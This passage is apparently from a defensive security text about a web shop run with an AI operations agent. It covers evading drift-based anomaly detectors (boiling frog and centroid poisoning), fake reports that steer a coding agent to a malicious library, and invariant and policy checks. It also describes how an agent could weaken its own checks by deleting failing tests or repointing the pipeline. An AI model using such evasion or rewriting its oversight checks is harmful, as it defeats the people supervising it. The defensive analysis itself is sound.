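After each day, the detector moves its baseline a fraction *a* of the way towards the new value. Let x<sub>t</sub> be the value on day *t* and b<sub>t</sub> the baseline after that day. The gap, g<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − b<sub>t−1</sub>, is the distance between the new value and the previous baseline. The detector raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold *h*. If the value rises by *r* each day:

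1. The baseline moves up by part of the gap: b<sub>t</sub> = b<sub>t−1</sub> + *a*g<sub>t</sub>.
2. The next value is x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + *r*.
3. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the next gap: g<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − *a*)g<sub>t</sub> + *r*.
4. The gap stops changing when g = (1 − *a*)g + *r*, which means that g = *r*/*a*.

If the value starts at the baseline, the gap grows towards *r*/*a* but never exceeds it. The detector therefore never flags a rise slower than *a* × *h* per day.

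With *a* = 0.1 and a threshold of 3, any rise below 0.3 gigabytes a day escapes detection. At 0.29 a day, the gap levels off at 2.9. After 100 days, the checkout sends out 49 gigabytes a day instead of 20, and the detector has raised no alarm. A rise of 0.5 a day would trigger an alarm on the ninth day. Real measurements also vary at random, so a careful attacker would stay further below the limit.

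The shop could make the baseline adapt more slowly. With *a* = 0.01, the attacker could add only about 3 gigabytes in 100 days. But if a legitimate new feature permanently added 10 gigabytes a day, the slower detector would raise alarms for 120 days instead of 12. These figures assume that the detector also updates its baseline with values it has flagged. If it excludes them, the alarms continue until someone resets the baseline.

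### The boiling frog attack

A team from the University of California, Berkeley and Intel studied this weakness in detectors for internet backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. The attacker in their study aims to flood a victim with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without the network's operator noticing. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported the first results in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*.

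Like the spectral signatures method, the detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. It treated the four main directions as normal traffic and flagged any measurement that lay too far outside them. The attacker added useless traffic, called chaff, to the route they planned to flood later. The chaff increased the variation along that route, which turned the detector's normal directions towards it. The detector then treated much of the later flood as normal.

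Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on data from Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of the simulated floods. Increasing traffic on the route by an average of 4% for one week could double that rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The attacker had to control only one node and add the most chaff when traffic there was already heavy.

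In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker began with a little chaff and added more each week. The operator retrained the detector weekly after removing any anomalies it had caught, but any chaff it had missed stayed in the training data and made the detector more tolerant the following week. With traffic growing by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

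### ANTIDOTE and robust statistics

The team then proposed a defence called ANTIDOTE (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, *Antidote*, 2009). It uses robust statistics, which a minority of extreme values cannot change much. Suppose the shop's checkout sends out 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 gigabytes on five days of a week, and an attacker pushes the figure to 60 on the other two.

| Measure | Five honest days | All seven days |
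|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 31.4 |
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 19.5 |
| Median absolute deviation, scaled | 0 | 1.5 |

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying it by 1.486 makes it comparable to the standard deviation when the data follows a normal distribution. A detector that allowed three standard deviations above the mean would now accept almost 90 gigabytes a day, while one that used the median and the scaled median absolute deviation instead would accept about 24.

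ANTIDOTE makes three changes to the original detector:

1. It measures traffic from a version of the median for data with many dimensions, instead of from the mean.
2. It looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation, instead of the largest variance.
3. It sets the alarm threshold with median-based estimates and a distribution that allows for more extreme values.

In the 2009 tests, moderate amounts of chaff made the original detector little better than random guessing. ANTIDOTE kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms, and it did about as well as the original without poisoning. But the poisoning methods all exploited PCA's reliance on variance, so the tests do not show how ANTIDOTE would perform against chaff designed to shift medians.

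Robust statistics also have a more basic limit, which is that most of the data must be uncorrupted. In the shop, the trojan patch affects every daily total. Suppose the detector compares each day's total with the median of the previous 19. If the total rises steadily by *r* a day, that median is the total from ten days earlier, so the gap is 10*r*. The moving baseline with *a* = 0.1 settles at the same gap, so a threshold of 3 again misses any rise below 0.3 a day.

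### How far an attacker can move the centre

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how much data an attacker needs to corrupt a simple detector. The detector represents each event as a point and tracks the centre of the normal ones. If a new point is within a fixed distance of the centre, called the radius, the detector accepts it and moves the centre slightly towards it. It rejects points further away and does not learn from them.

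The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point outside the radius. The fastest way is to keep submitting points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the harmful point. How quickly the centre moves depends on the detector's memory. Let *n* be the number of points the detector starts with, *i* the number the attacker adds, and *D* the distance the centre moves, measured in radii.

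- If the detector remembers everything, *D* is at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*), where ln is the natural logarithm.
- If it gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/*n*, *D* = *i*/*n*.

The fixed-weight rule is the shop's moving baseline with *a* = 1/*n*. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the formulas give these minimum numbers of attack points:

| Distance to move the centre | Remembers everything | Fixed weight |
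|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | About 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | About 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | About 147,400 | 5,000 |

With unlimited memory, each new point moves the baseline less than the one before, so an attacker needs a very large number of points to shift it far. The detector also adapts slowly to legitimate change, so Kloft and Laskov consider unlimited memory of little practical use.

Those figures assume that every new point comes from the attacker. In practice, honest points pull the centre back towards where it started. Suppose the attacker supplies a share *v* of the points. Each attack point pulls the centre forward from a distance of one radius, and each honest point pulls it back from an average distance of *D*. The two forces balance when *v* × 1 = (1 − *v*) × *D*, so on average the centre moves no further than:

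*D* = *v* ÷ (1 − *v*)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 20% can move it by at most 0.25, however long they continue. This is a much stronger guarantee than a slow learning rate gives, but it holds only if honest behaviour stays centred on the original point and the detector keeps accepting honest points after the centre has moved.

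Kloft and Laskov tested their results on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, along with 20 real exploits. An attacker who controlled all new data needed to add points equal to between 2% and 35% of the original training set. When honest traffic continued, they calculated that the attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit that was hardest to hide, the simulated attack failed at 14% of traffic and succeeded at 16%, close to the calculated 15.2%.

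Supplying 15% of the traffic would take a lot of resources on a busy public site, but a single computer could do it on a page that the shop's customers rarely visit. The exploits also lay no more than 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so the attacker never had to move the centre far.

A shifted centre leaves some honest points outside the accepted region, so false alarms increase as the attack progresses. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period, such as a day, before the detector learns from it. If the false-alarm rate rises too far, the defender stops the updates. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was workable for a detector with a normal false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A stricter limit could block updates almost permanently. Someone also has to spend time identifying which alarms are false.

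Researchers have also tried to clean the data before a detector learns from it. Kloft and Laskov describe work from 2008 and 2009 in which Gabriela Cretu and colleagues trained several small models on different parts of the past data and rejected anything that some of them classified as abnormal. This can remove accidental contamination, but an attacker who knows the models can create data that they all classify as normal.

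Later work suggests that vulnerability depends on what the detector monitors. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied autoencoders that keep learning while they monitor industrial control systems. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. They managed to poison these detectors, but judged them more robust than detectors in other fields. This finding may not apply to a web shop, because physical laws tie a plant's sensor readings together, while little prevents a stranger from sending a shop unusual requests.

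### Fixed references and cumulative sums

A defender can keep a fixed reference beside the moving baseline. The shop might set the reference at 20 gigabytes a day, measured during a period that engineers have checked, and raise an alarm whenever the daily total is more than 10 gigabytes above it. The moving baseline still catches sudden jumps. On day 35, the fixed reference catches the rise of 0.29 gigabytes a day, when the checkout is sending out just over 30 gigabytes.

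A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) can detect the same rise much earlier. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Instead of judging each value separately, it adds up small excesses over a fixed target μ:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − μ − *k*)

The sum starts at zero. The allowance *k* is the daily excess the defender is willing to ignore. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from falling below zero during a long quiet period and hiding a later rise. The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a chosen level.

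Suppose the checkout sends out a steady 0.5 gigabytes a day more than the target, the allowance is 0.25 and the alarm level is 4. The sum grows by 0.25 a day, reaching 4 on day 16 and exceeding it on day 17. A detector with a threshold of 3 would never flag this excess. The same CUSUM test would flag the rise of 0.29 a day on day six, when the daily total is 1.74 gigabytes above normal.

The target must stay fixed for this to work. If the shop used its moving baseline as the target, the baseline would soon absorb the steady excess, and the sum would peak at about 0.86, far below the alarm level.

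CUSUM's sensitivity also makes it prone to false alarms. If the daily total varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 gigabyte, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 77 days. Doubling the alarm level to 8 gigabytes would reduce that to about one every two years, but the test would then take 33 days to flag the steady excess of 0.5 gigabytes a day. An attacker could also stay below the allowance indefinitely. A leak of 0.2 gigabytes a day would add up to 73 gigabytes in a year, enough to hold many customer records.

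### Checking who supplies the data

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* gives an example in which false reports steer a coding agent towards a malicious library, and proposes checking whether one source accounts for most of the bad results. The paper gives no figures, but invented ones can show why this check works.

Suppose 200 honest customers each file five reports about the secure library, and ten each file five about the malicious one. An attacker with one access key then files 270 false reports that the secure library failed and 450 that the malicious one succeeded.

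| | Secure library | Malicious library |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 970 of 1,000 successful (97%) | 30 of 50 successful (60%) |
| All reports | 970 of 1,270 successful (76%) | 480 of 500 successful (96%) |
| Attacker's share of all reports | 21% | 90% |
| Attacker's share of failures | 90% | 0% |
| Attacker's share of successes | 0% | 94% |

If the attacker spreads these reports over a year, the success rates change too slowly for a moving baseline to flag them. The shop can still detect the attack by checking each source's share of the failures, because one key still accounts for 90% of the secure library's failures at the end of the year. The shop should calculate shares separately for successes and failures. A source that files 21% of all reports might be a large customer, but one customer should rarely account for nearly all the failures of a library that works for everyone else.

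The shop can also limit each customer's influence in advance. If it calculates a success rate for each customer and averages those rates, the attacker counts as one customer among many. The secure library then scores 96.5% and the malicious one 63.6%, so the agent keeps choosing the secure one. However, a large customer who has tested a library thousands of times has no more influence than someone who tried it once.

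An attacker can get around this limit by opening more accounts. In this example, 22 accounts that each criticise the secure library and praise the malicious one would be enough to reverse the ranking, and no single account would have a suspicious share. The shop might catch this by following the paper's advice on fake user ratings, which is to look for sudden surges from one region or range of internet addresses and for reports that arrive at fixed intervals. A patient attacker could avoid both signs, so the shop might also give new accounts less weight. Rarely used libraries would remain the easiest to manipulate because they have few honest reports.

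An attacker who can change how the system counts reports doesn't need to submit false ones. The paper therefore also recommends auditing changes to the scoring rules. In its example, someone redefines success so that a web server's "not found" response counts as success instead of its normal response. That edit would probably take one line in a configuration file, and checking each customer's share of the reports would not reveal it.

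### Honest systems drift too

A fixed reference will also raise alarms about legitimate growth. If the shop's orders double in a year, its outgoing data may double as well and set off the same alarm every day.

Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real traffic from Abilene, but it changed so much that their original detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attack. In their 2009 study, they therefore tested the boiling frog attack on simulated traffic that stayed stable over several weeks. They argue that the attack's success under conditions this easy for the detector is strong evidence against the detector. They acknowledge that a detector that learns from changing data cannot easily distinguish legitimate drift from poisoning.

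The defender can account for some of the growth by measuring a ratio, such as outgoing data per order. At 1,000 orders a day, 20 gigabytes is 20 megabytes per order. If orders and outgoing data both double, the ratio stays the same. If the trojan patch raises the total to 49 gigabytes while orders stay level, the ratio rises to 49 megabytes per order. The order count should come from a source that the patch cannot alter, such as the bank's record of payments. Some references, such as the agent's permissions, hardly need to grow, because the shop can handle twice as many orders without giving the agent new ones.

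When the ratio itself changes for a good reason, someone has to approve a new reference. Replacing the reference on a schedule, without requiring a reason, would bring back the original weakness. If the shop reset its reference to the current level every 100 days and allowed 10 gigabytes above it, an attacker could add almost 10 gigabytes in each period. That is less than the 30 gigabytes the moving baseline allowed, but the total would have no upper limit.

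An engineer who approves a new reference should therefore name the change that caused the growth and check that it explains the amount of growth. They should also compare the new level with the original reference, because a series of small increases can each have a plausible explanation. The shop's operations agent should not have permission to reset the reference, because if someone asks it to clear a recurring alarm, the easiest fix is to accept the current level as normal.

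## Invariant checking for code and configuration

A fixed limit on outgoing data catches slow drift because gradual change cannot move the limit. Invariant checking applies the same idea to the rules a system must follow. An outlier detector measures how much a change differs from earlier ones, so an attacker can evade it by making the change look ordinary. An invariant check tests only whether a stated property still holds. The change's size, author and timing don't affect the result, so even a one-line edit by a trusted developer during office hours fails if it breaks the property.

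The shop might start with three invariants:

- No refund exceeds its payment.
- No job outside the access-administration group can change access policies.
- Every program checks the certificates of the servers it contacts.

Splitting an attack across patches does not evade such a check. Either of the two refund patches described earlier, applied alone, leaves one limit in place, so the invariant holds after the first patch and fails after the second. The check needs no record of the first patch because it tests the program that results from both.

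The wording of these rules matters, though. A customer who paid $100 could claim two refunds of $60 without breaking the first rule, so that rule should limit the total refunded on each order. An attacker could add their own certificate authority to the trusted list without breaking the third rule. Programs would still check every certificate, but they would accept the attacker's, so the rule must also cover the list.

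### Turning an access policy into a formula

Access policies suit this method because they are short, precise and free of loops. *CloudFix* (2025), which uses language models to repair faulty policies, defines an access request by who is asking, what they want to do, which resource is involved, and circumstances such as the time or internet address. A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain requests. The platform grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does.

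If A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>m</sub> are the conditions in the "allow" statements and D<sub>1</sub> to D<sub>n</sub> those in the "deny" statements, the whole policy is one formula:

P = (A<sub>1</sub> or … or A<sub>m</sub>) and not (D<sub>1</sub> or … or D<sub>n</sub>)

Suppose a new policy N lets the shop's site-maintenance role upload help pages and change access policies. A reference policy R allows everything except changes to access policies by anyone outside the access-administration group. With *p* for the account or role, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource:

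N: *p* = site-maintenance, and either (*a* = upload and *r* begins with "help/") or *a* = change-policy

R: not (*a* = change-policy and *p* is outside access-administration)

The new policy stays within the reference if every request that satisfies N also satisfies R. A solver looks for an exception, which is a request that satisfies "N and not R":

1. "Not R" means that *a* = change-policy and *p* is outside access-administration.
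2. This rules out the upload, so the action must be change-policy.
3. N then requires *p* = site-maintenance, which is outside the group.
4. Any resource completes the request, for example the payment service's policy.

The solver has found a forbidden request that the new policy would allow. If no such request existed, it would have proved that the new policy allows nothing the reference forbids, even among requests nobody thought to test.

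### Zelkova

AWS built a tool called Zelkova to make these comparisons. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) describes how it translates policies into formulas for SMT solvers, programs that look for values that satisfy formulas involving text, numbers and other kinds of data. Some customers had been searching their policies for risky patterns, such as wildcards, but such searches ignore how the statements in a policy interact. Others had tried to list every possible request, but there were far too many.

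In one of the paper's examples, adding a prefix to a condition opens a message queue to the public. The queue originally accepts messages from anyone, provided that they come through one named source. The prefix, "ForAllValues", changes the condition to "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source now satisfies the condition, so anyone can send messages to the queue. The edit looks like a technical refinement, but Zelkova classifies the first version as closed to the public and the second as open.

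Wildcards make the comparison PSPACE-complete, the same class of difficulty as the permission problem without creation that Harrison and colleagues analysed. In practice, most policies are easy to check, and Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer, because small differences in wording can prevent one of them from finishing. AWS had to build an extra solver for difficult text patterns. It was the fastest in only 525 of two million checks, but these were often checks that the other two could not finish.

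In 2018, Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of requests a day. One of its solvers, cvc5, now processes about a billion calls a day across Amazon's products, according to *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

Zelkova returns "unknown" if a solver runs out of time or a policy contains something Zelkova cannot translate. The shop should treat "unknown" as a failure, because an attacker could otherwise write a policy complicated enough to escape the check. Backes and colleagues report Zelkova's speed and scale, but not how many harmful changes it has stopped, so its detection rate against attackers is unknown.

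### Checking a change for new access

IAM Access Analyzer makes Zelkova's comparisons available to AWS customers. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a check called CheckNoNewAccess, which fails if a new policy allows anything the existing one doesn't. In one example, the existing policy lets people start and stop only the servers labelled with their own name. The new version lists the same two actions without that condition. A reviewer who looked only for added actions would find none, but the check fails because people could now stop each other's servers.

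AWS also shows how to run the check on every pull request. The pipeline compares the proposed policy with a reference, then checks for particular sensitive actions, such as switching off the audit log. If either check fails, the pipeline posts a comment on the pull request. The shop's agent merges small configuration edits by itself, so a failed check would have to block the merge rather than only post a comment.

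Access Analyzer also looks for excessive access in policies already in force, but this is slower. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* gives a delay of up to 30 minutes after a policy changes, and up to 24 hours after some organisation-wide changes. An agent that gained a permission could use it many times in half an hour. AWS chose to accept some false alarms by having the tool report outsider access whenever it can't determine whether a statement grants it.

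### The previous version or the approved one

CheckNoNewAccess can compare an edited policy with its existing version or with a separate reference policy. When someone edits a policy in the AWS console, the check uses the existing version, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. A request can instead include a reference policy in the field meant for the existing one, and AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* links to samples for this purpose. The comparison is the same either way, but the results diverge as changes accumulate.

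Suppose the shop lets its agent merge a configuration change without human approval if the change adds at most one permission. The agent makes 20 such changes after an engineer approves the access settings as a whole.

| After change number | New since the previous version | New since the approved version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Each change passes when compared with the previous version. Comparing the current version with the approved one shows all 20 permissions together, so an engineer can see that several of them lead towards the payment data. Requiring approval for every new permission would not solve the problem if engineers compared each request only with the previous version before approving it.

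The approved version should therefore change only when someone has reviewed and accepted the whole difference between it and its replacement. If the pipeline replaced it automatically after each successful merge, it would always be the same as the previous version.

A check for new access also misses harm caused by removing access. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that can compare policies written in Cedar, a language that applications use to decide who can do what. In its example, a developer of a photo-sharing application splits one long rule into three short ones. The new rules look equivalent, but the comparison shows that they allow less, because one of them blocks access to all private photos, even for their owners. Such a change would pass CheckNoNewAccess because it only removes access. In the shop, a similar edit could lock engineers out of the audit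 log just before an attack, so the comparison should cover both added and removed access.

### Why one policy is not enough

A request can depend on several policies at once. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role in one customer account that requests read access to a photo store in another.

| Photo store's policy | Ace's own policy | Result |
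|---|---|---|
| Allows Ace's account | None | Denied |
| None | Allows Ace to read the photos | Denied |
| Allows Ace's account | Allows Ace to read the photos | Allowed |

A tool that checks each policy separately and requires both to allow the request would wrongly report no access for the last row. The store's policy names Ace's account but not Ace, so on its own it does not allow Ace's request. The platform grants access because the store's policy gives the account access, and the account delegates that access to Ace.

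Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models this delegation and uses Zelkova for the individual policies. They tested it on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and its answers always matched those of the real authorization engine. AWS's documentation did not match the engine in two unusual cases, and the company corrected the documentation. The tool answered 99% of one million requests within 349 milliseconds. One team at Amazon uses it to test changes to organisation-wide limits before applying them, checking that the new limits allow nothing forbidden and block nothing that applications need.

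In June 2025, AWS added a similar analysis of combined policies to Access Analyzer. According to the AWS (2025) announcement, it checks once a day who inside an organisation can reach selected storage and database resources. It does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

Even a complete model of the cloud platform's policies would not show all of the shop's effective permissions. In the three-grant example, suppose engineers had approved membership in the access-administration group for the job that withdraws access from former staff, and had put the job's role on the list of roles allowed to change policies. A check on the role's policy would pass, but it would miss the agent's route through the help-page job, because the agent edits that job in the code repository, which the platform's policies do not cover.

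The shop must therefore calculate what each account and job can reach, as TAC does for AWS, and apply the invariant to the result. The check of the rule about jobs would then fail as soon as the help-page job could change policies. A limit of one new permission per change must also count effective permissions, since one new link in the graph can create hundreds of routes.

Policies also don't specify what happens to data after someone has read it. If one job may read customer records and write to a shared folder, and another may publish that folder, the records can become public even though each request is allowed. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026), which covers cloud platforms for connected devices, found no earlier work that verified how data flows under such policies.

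### Verifying a network change

An operations agent may also change how traffic moves through a network. A single snapshot can show whether a server is reachable, but not whether a change moved only the traffic it was meant to move. *Relational Network Verification* (2024) presents Rela, a tool that compares the network before and after a proposed change:

1. A simulator calculates the paths that traffic takes under the old and new configurations.
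2. Software groups traffic that the network treats in the same way.
3. An engineer describes how certain paths should change and requires the rest to stay the same.
4. Rela checks every group against that description and reports any that do not match.

The instruction to keep everything else the same makes the description short. In tests on complex changes to a global network with more than 1,000 routers, 93% of descriptions needed fewer than ten terms. Rela checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes. Rela is much slower than Zelkova, but fast enough for planned work.

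In one case from that network, engineers ran Rela on the first version of a change meant to move some traffic to a new path. Rela reported 15 violations showing that the traffic had not moved at all. It also reported groups of unexpected changes elsewhere. The engineers had to investigate each group, and found that all of these changes came from simulation faults or harmless side effects. After they corrected the original change and refined its description, Rela passed it automatically.

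Rela checks simulated paths, not live ones, so simulation faults can also hide a real problem. Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports analysing networks of thousands of devices within minutes. The demands have also grown. Hoyan, a verifier for a large provider's network, had to check hundreds of routers within hours in 2017 and more than 2,000 within minutes in 2024 (Yuan, 2025).

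### Assertions and property-based tests

Programs are harder to check than policies because programs contain loops and can build data of any size. No algorithm can decide for every program whether an invariant always holds, so most projects test it on some inputs or enforce it while the program runs.

Property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000 with their tool QuickCheck, generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for each one. For the shop, it would generate random orders, payments and series of refunds, and check that the total refunded never exceeds the amount paid. An ordinary test might try one refund of $50 on a payment of $100. The generated tests would soon include two large refunds, or one larger than the payment, and so expose the errors in the two refund patches. Savitha Ravi and Michael Coblenz reported in 2025 that the average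 property-based test in the Python projects they studied caught about 50 times as many deliberately inserted errors as the average ordinary test. Those errors were small random edits, though, and an attacker would choose an error that random inputs are unlikely to reveal.

The trojan discount code is an error of that kind, and checking a general rule instead of a single result does not make the right discount code easier to guess.

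An assertion is a check inside a program that stops the program if a condition is false. It can catch a backdoor even when engineers don't know the trigger. Suppose the warehouse system asserts, before it releases a parcel, that the bank or the gift-card system has a record of full payment. When the attacker uses the secret code, the assertion fails and the parcel stays in the warehouse. This detects the patch only after it has gone live, but it prevents the loss and shows engineers which order to examine. The assertion should be outside the checkout, or the patch that adds the backdoor could remove it.

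The pipeline can also test certificate validation directly. Before each merge, it could have the delivery-cost service contact a test server with an untrusted certificate and require the connection to fail. The code that the contaminated agents wrote in Roesner and Kohno's experiments would have failed this test, regardless of how it was phrased. New code that opens its own connection would need its own test, so the shop might send all outgoing connections through one component and test that component.

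Configuration changes can defeat these checks. Python, for example, ignores every "assert" statement when run with its optimisation option, so a one-word change to a startup file could disable all the shop's assertions without changing the code. Checks that protect money or access should therefore use ordinary conditions that raise an error, and a separate invariant should check the startup options.

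### Comparing old and new code

A patch that should only make a program faster should leave its results unchanged, which is a convenient invariant to check. The shop could replay a day of recorded orders through the old and new checkouts and list every difference. Saturday's patch should change the number of requests to the delivery-cost service but not any prices.

*Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how AWS replaced the authorization engine that decides about a billion requests a second. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* (2026) reports that engineers checked the new engine against quadrillions of real authorization decisions. Even that many recorded requests might not include an attacker's secret trigger, because nobody sends it before the attack. AWS also wrote specifications and proved that the new engine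 met them. Such proofs cover inputs that nobody has recorded, but few organisations have the resources to produce them for ordinary code.

Comparing results is less useful when a patch is meant to change them, as most repairs are, because someone then has to decide which differences are part of the repair.

### Invariants learned from past runs

If nobody has written down a program's invariants, software can propose some. Michael Ernst and colleagues developed Daikon for this purpose in the late 1990s. It works by elimination:

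1. Daikon records the values of variables each time a function starts and finishes.
2. It begins with a large set of candidate rules, such as "*x* is never zero", "*x* is at most *y*" or "this list is sorted".
3. It deletes every candidate that any recorded run contradicts.
4. It reports the remaining rules that are unlikely to have survived by chance.

Daikon might infer from the shop's refund function that a refund never exceeds the payment. It might also infer that every payment is in euros, because the recorded customers all used euros. An engineer has to remove rules like the second one, or the first order in dollars will cause an alarm.

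Jeremy Nimmer and Ernst measured the accuracy of Daikon's rules in 2002 by giving them to a tool that tries to prove properties of a program. The tool could prove more than 90% of the rules, and Daikon had found more than 90% of the rules needed for the proofs. The programs were small and the needed rules concerned ordinary runtime errors, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate security rules would be in a large system.

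A 2009 system called ClearView used learned invariants to protect running programs. In a test, a hostile team attacked Firefox with ten exploits. ClearView blocked all ten, and for seven it also generated a patch that kept the browser working through the attack. Separate monitors detected the attacks, and the learned invariants helped ClearView choose the repair, so the test is better evidence that invariants help repair known failures than that they help detect hidden ones.

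Daikon learns by elimination, so one poisoned run that contradicts a rule is enough to delete it, whereas the median in the previous section could tolerate a minority of false values. If an attacker can cause a single excessive refund during the learning period, perhaps by persuading a support worker to make an exception, Daikon discards the rule that would have caught the later attack. Allowing a few exceptions would help, but the attacker could then supply more of them.

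The shop can reduce this danger by learning rules only from controlled runs of an approved version and having an engineer sign off on them. It could then run the patched version on the same inputs, learn the rules again, and treat any missing rule as a warning. The inputs would have to include attempts at excessive refunds, because otherwise the shop would learn the same refund rule from both versions even though the patch had removed the limit.

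### Invariants written by language models

Language models can propose rules from documentation and function names as well as from past runs. Muhammad Maaz, Liam DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers properties of Python code, writes property-based tests for them, and reports the failures. They ran it on 100 popular packages. Of the reports sampled for manual review, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. Of the 21 reports that a ranking scheme scored highest, 86% described real bugs. These results show that a model can write useful rules for unfamiliar code, but that a person or another test has to filter them. They don't give a detection rate for backdoors, because the agent was looking for accidental bugs.

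Code-Augur, the vulnerability-finding system described earlier, similarly turns unstated security assumptions into checks. Amazon's development tool Kiro checks written requirements for contradictions and gaps before a model writes any code. Amazon Science claims that this makes the code more accurate, but gives no error rates. A solver can prove that two requirements contradict each other, but it can't detect that a consistent set of requirements omits a limit on refunds.

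A model that reads the patched code may also describe what the code does instead of what it should do. After reading the second refund patch, it might propose the rule that a refund can be any positive amount, and the patch would pass. The reviewer in the browser-cookie case made a related mistake by treating both changes as intended. The shop should therefore have a model derive the rules from the approved version and its documentation before that model sees the patch, and preferably use a different model from the one that wrote the patch.

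### Nobody can list every property

The most common objection to invariant checking is that it protects only the properties someone has thought of. Xu (2024) writes in *High-Quality Network Specifications via Coverage Analysis and Relational Abstractions* that preventing network misconfigurations by testing or verification requires a complete and precise description of how the network should behave. AWS storage engineers similarly say that code specifications are often large and complex, that experts have to write them, and that they must keep changing along with the software.

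Comparing a configuration with an approved reference answers much of this objection. An engineer doesn't have to list every dangerous permission if the rule forbids anything the reference doesn't allow, just as Rela's users don't have to list every path that should stay the same. The engineer may still have approved a bad reference, and every legitimate new permission will fail the check until someone approves it. None of these papers measured how many alarms this causes, which depends on how often the organization needs new permissions.

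This reply is weaker for code, because most patches are supposed to change what a program does. A short list of invariants can still cover the worst outcomes. The shop may have thousands of functions, but money and goods leave it in only a few ways, such as refunds, parcels and payments to suppliers, and each needs a limit. These limits would stop the trojan discount code even though none of them is specific to discount codes. They would not stop a patch that copies customer data to a place where the checkout normally sends data, or one that subtly favours one supplier.

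Learned and model-written rules can add to the list of invariants, but they tend to describe behaviour already visible in the code, its documents or past runs, so they won't include a rule that the original developers never considered. This limits how many attacks invariant checking can catch, but doesn't make it less useful against the attacks it covers. A broken invariant is easier to act on than an outlier alarm because the reviewer can see which property failed and often gets an input or request that breaks it.

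### Whoever can change the rules can defeat them

An attacker who cannot get past a check may try to edit it. The agent could raise the refund limit, add a job to the access-administration group, remove a step from the file that defines the pipeline, or replace the approved policy with the current one. Checks can also be weakened without an attacker, since deleting a failing test is a quick way to make a build pass.

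The rules should therefore be stored where the agent can't change them. In AWS's walkthrough, the reference policy and the list of sensitive actions are stored separately from the repository that holds the proposed policies. This helps only if the author of a change can't access that storage and the pipeline's own definition is equally protected. An agent that can edit the definition could leave the reference policy untouched and point the pipeline at a different file. The pipeline should load both the rules and its own definition from the last approved version, never from the pull request it is checking.

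Changes to group membership, lists of trusted certificate authorities, startup options or the definition of a "payment" can all weaken a rule without changing its text. The shop should protect these in the same way. It can also add an invariant that no agent, and no job an agent can edit, can change the rules or anything they depend on. Like the rule about access policies, this one has to use effective permissions, because an agent could reach the rules through a build job, which would be harder to notice than a direct permission to edit them.

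These measures stop an ordinary contributor, a corrupted model or the agent itself from rewriting the rules, but not an attacker with a stolen administrator account that can approve new rules. Requiring approval from two administrators would force the attacker to steal a second administrator's account or deceive its owner. The second administrator should also see the full diff against the last approved rules.

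## Testing a patch again with independent evidence

Invariant checks cover only the properties someone has written down. Defenders rely on tests and reviewers for everything else, and these often start from the same evidence as the patch. A repair agent may use one bug report or exploit both to write a patch and then to declare it correct. If that evidence is false or incomplete, the patch can be wrong and still pass. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, call this the oracle-reuse problem. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct.

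The main example is plexus-utils, a library that Java build tools use to unpack archives. A malicious archive could make the library write files outside the chosen folder. In 2016, the developers added a check that each file's path began with the chosen folder's path, which stopped the reported attack. But the check compared the paths only as text, so a neighbouring folder called "target_old" counted as part of "target". Rerunning the reported attack would not have revealed this gap, which the developers closed more than nine years later.

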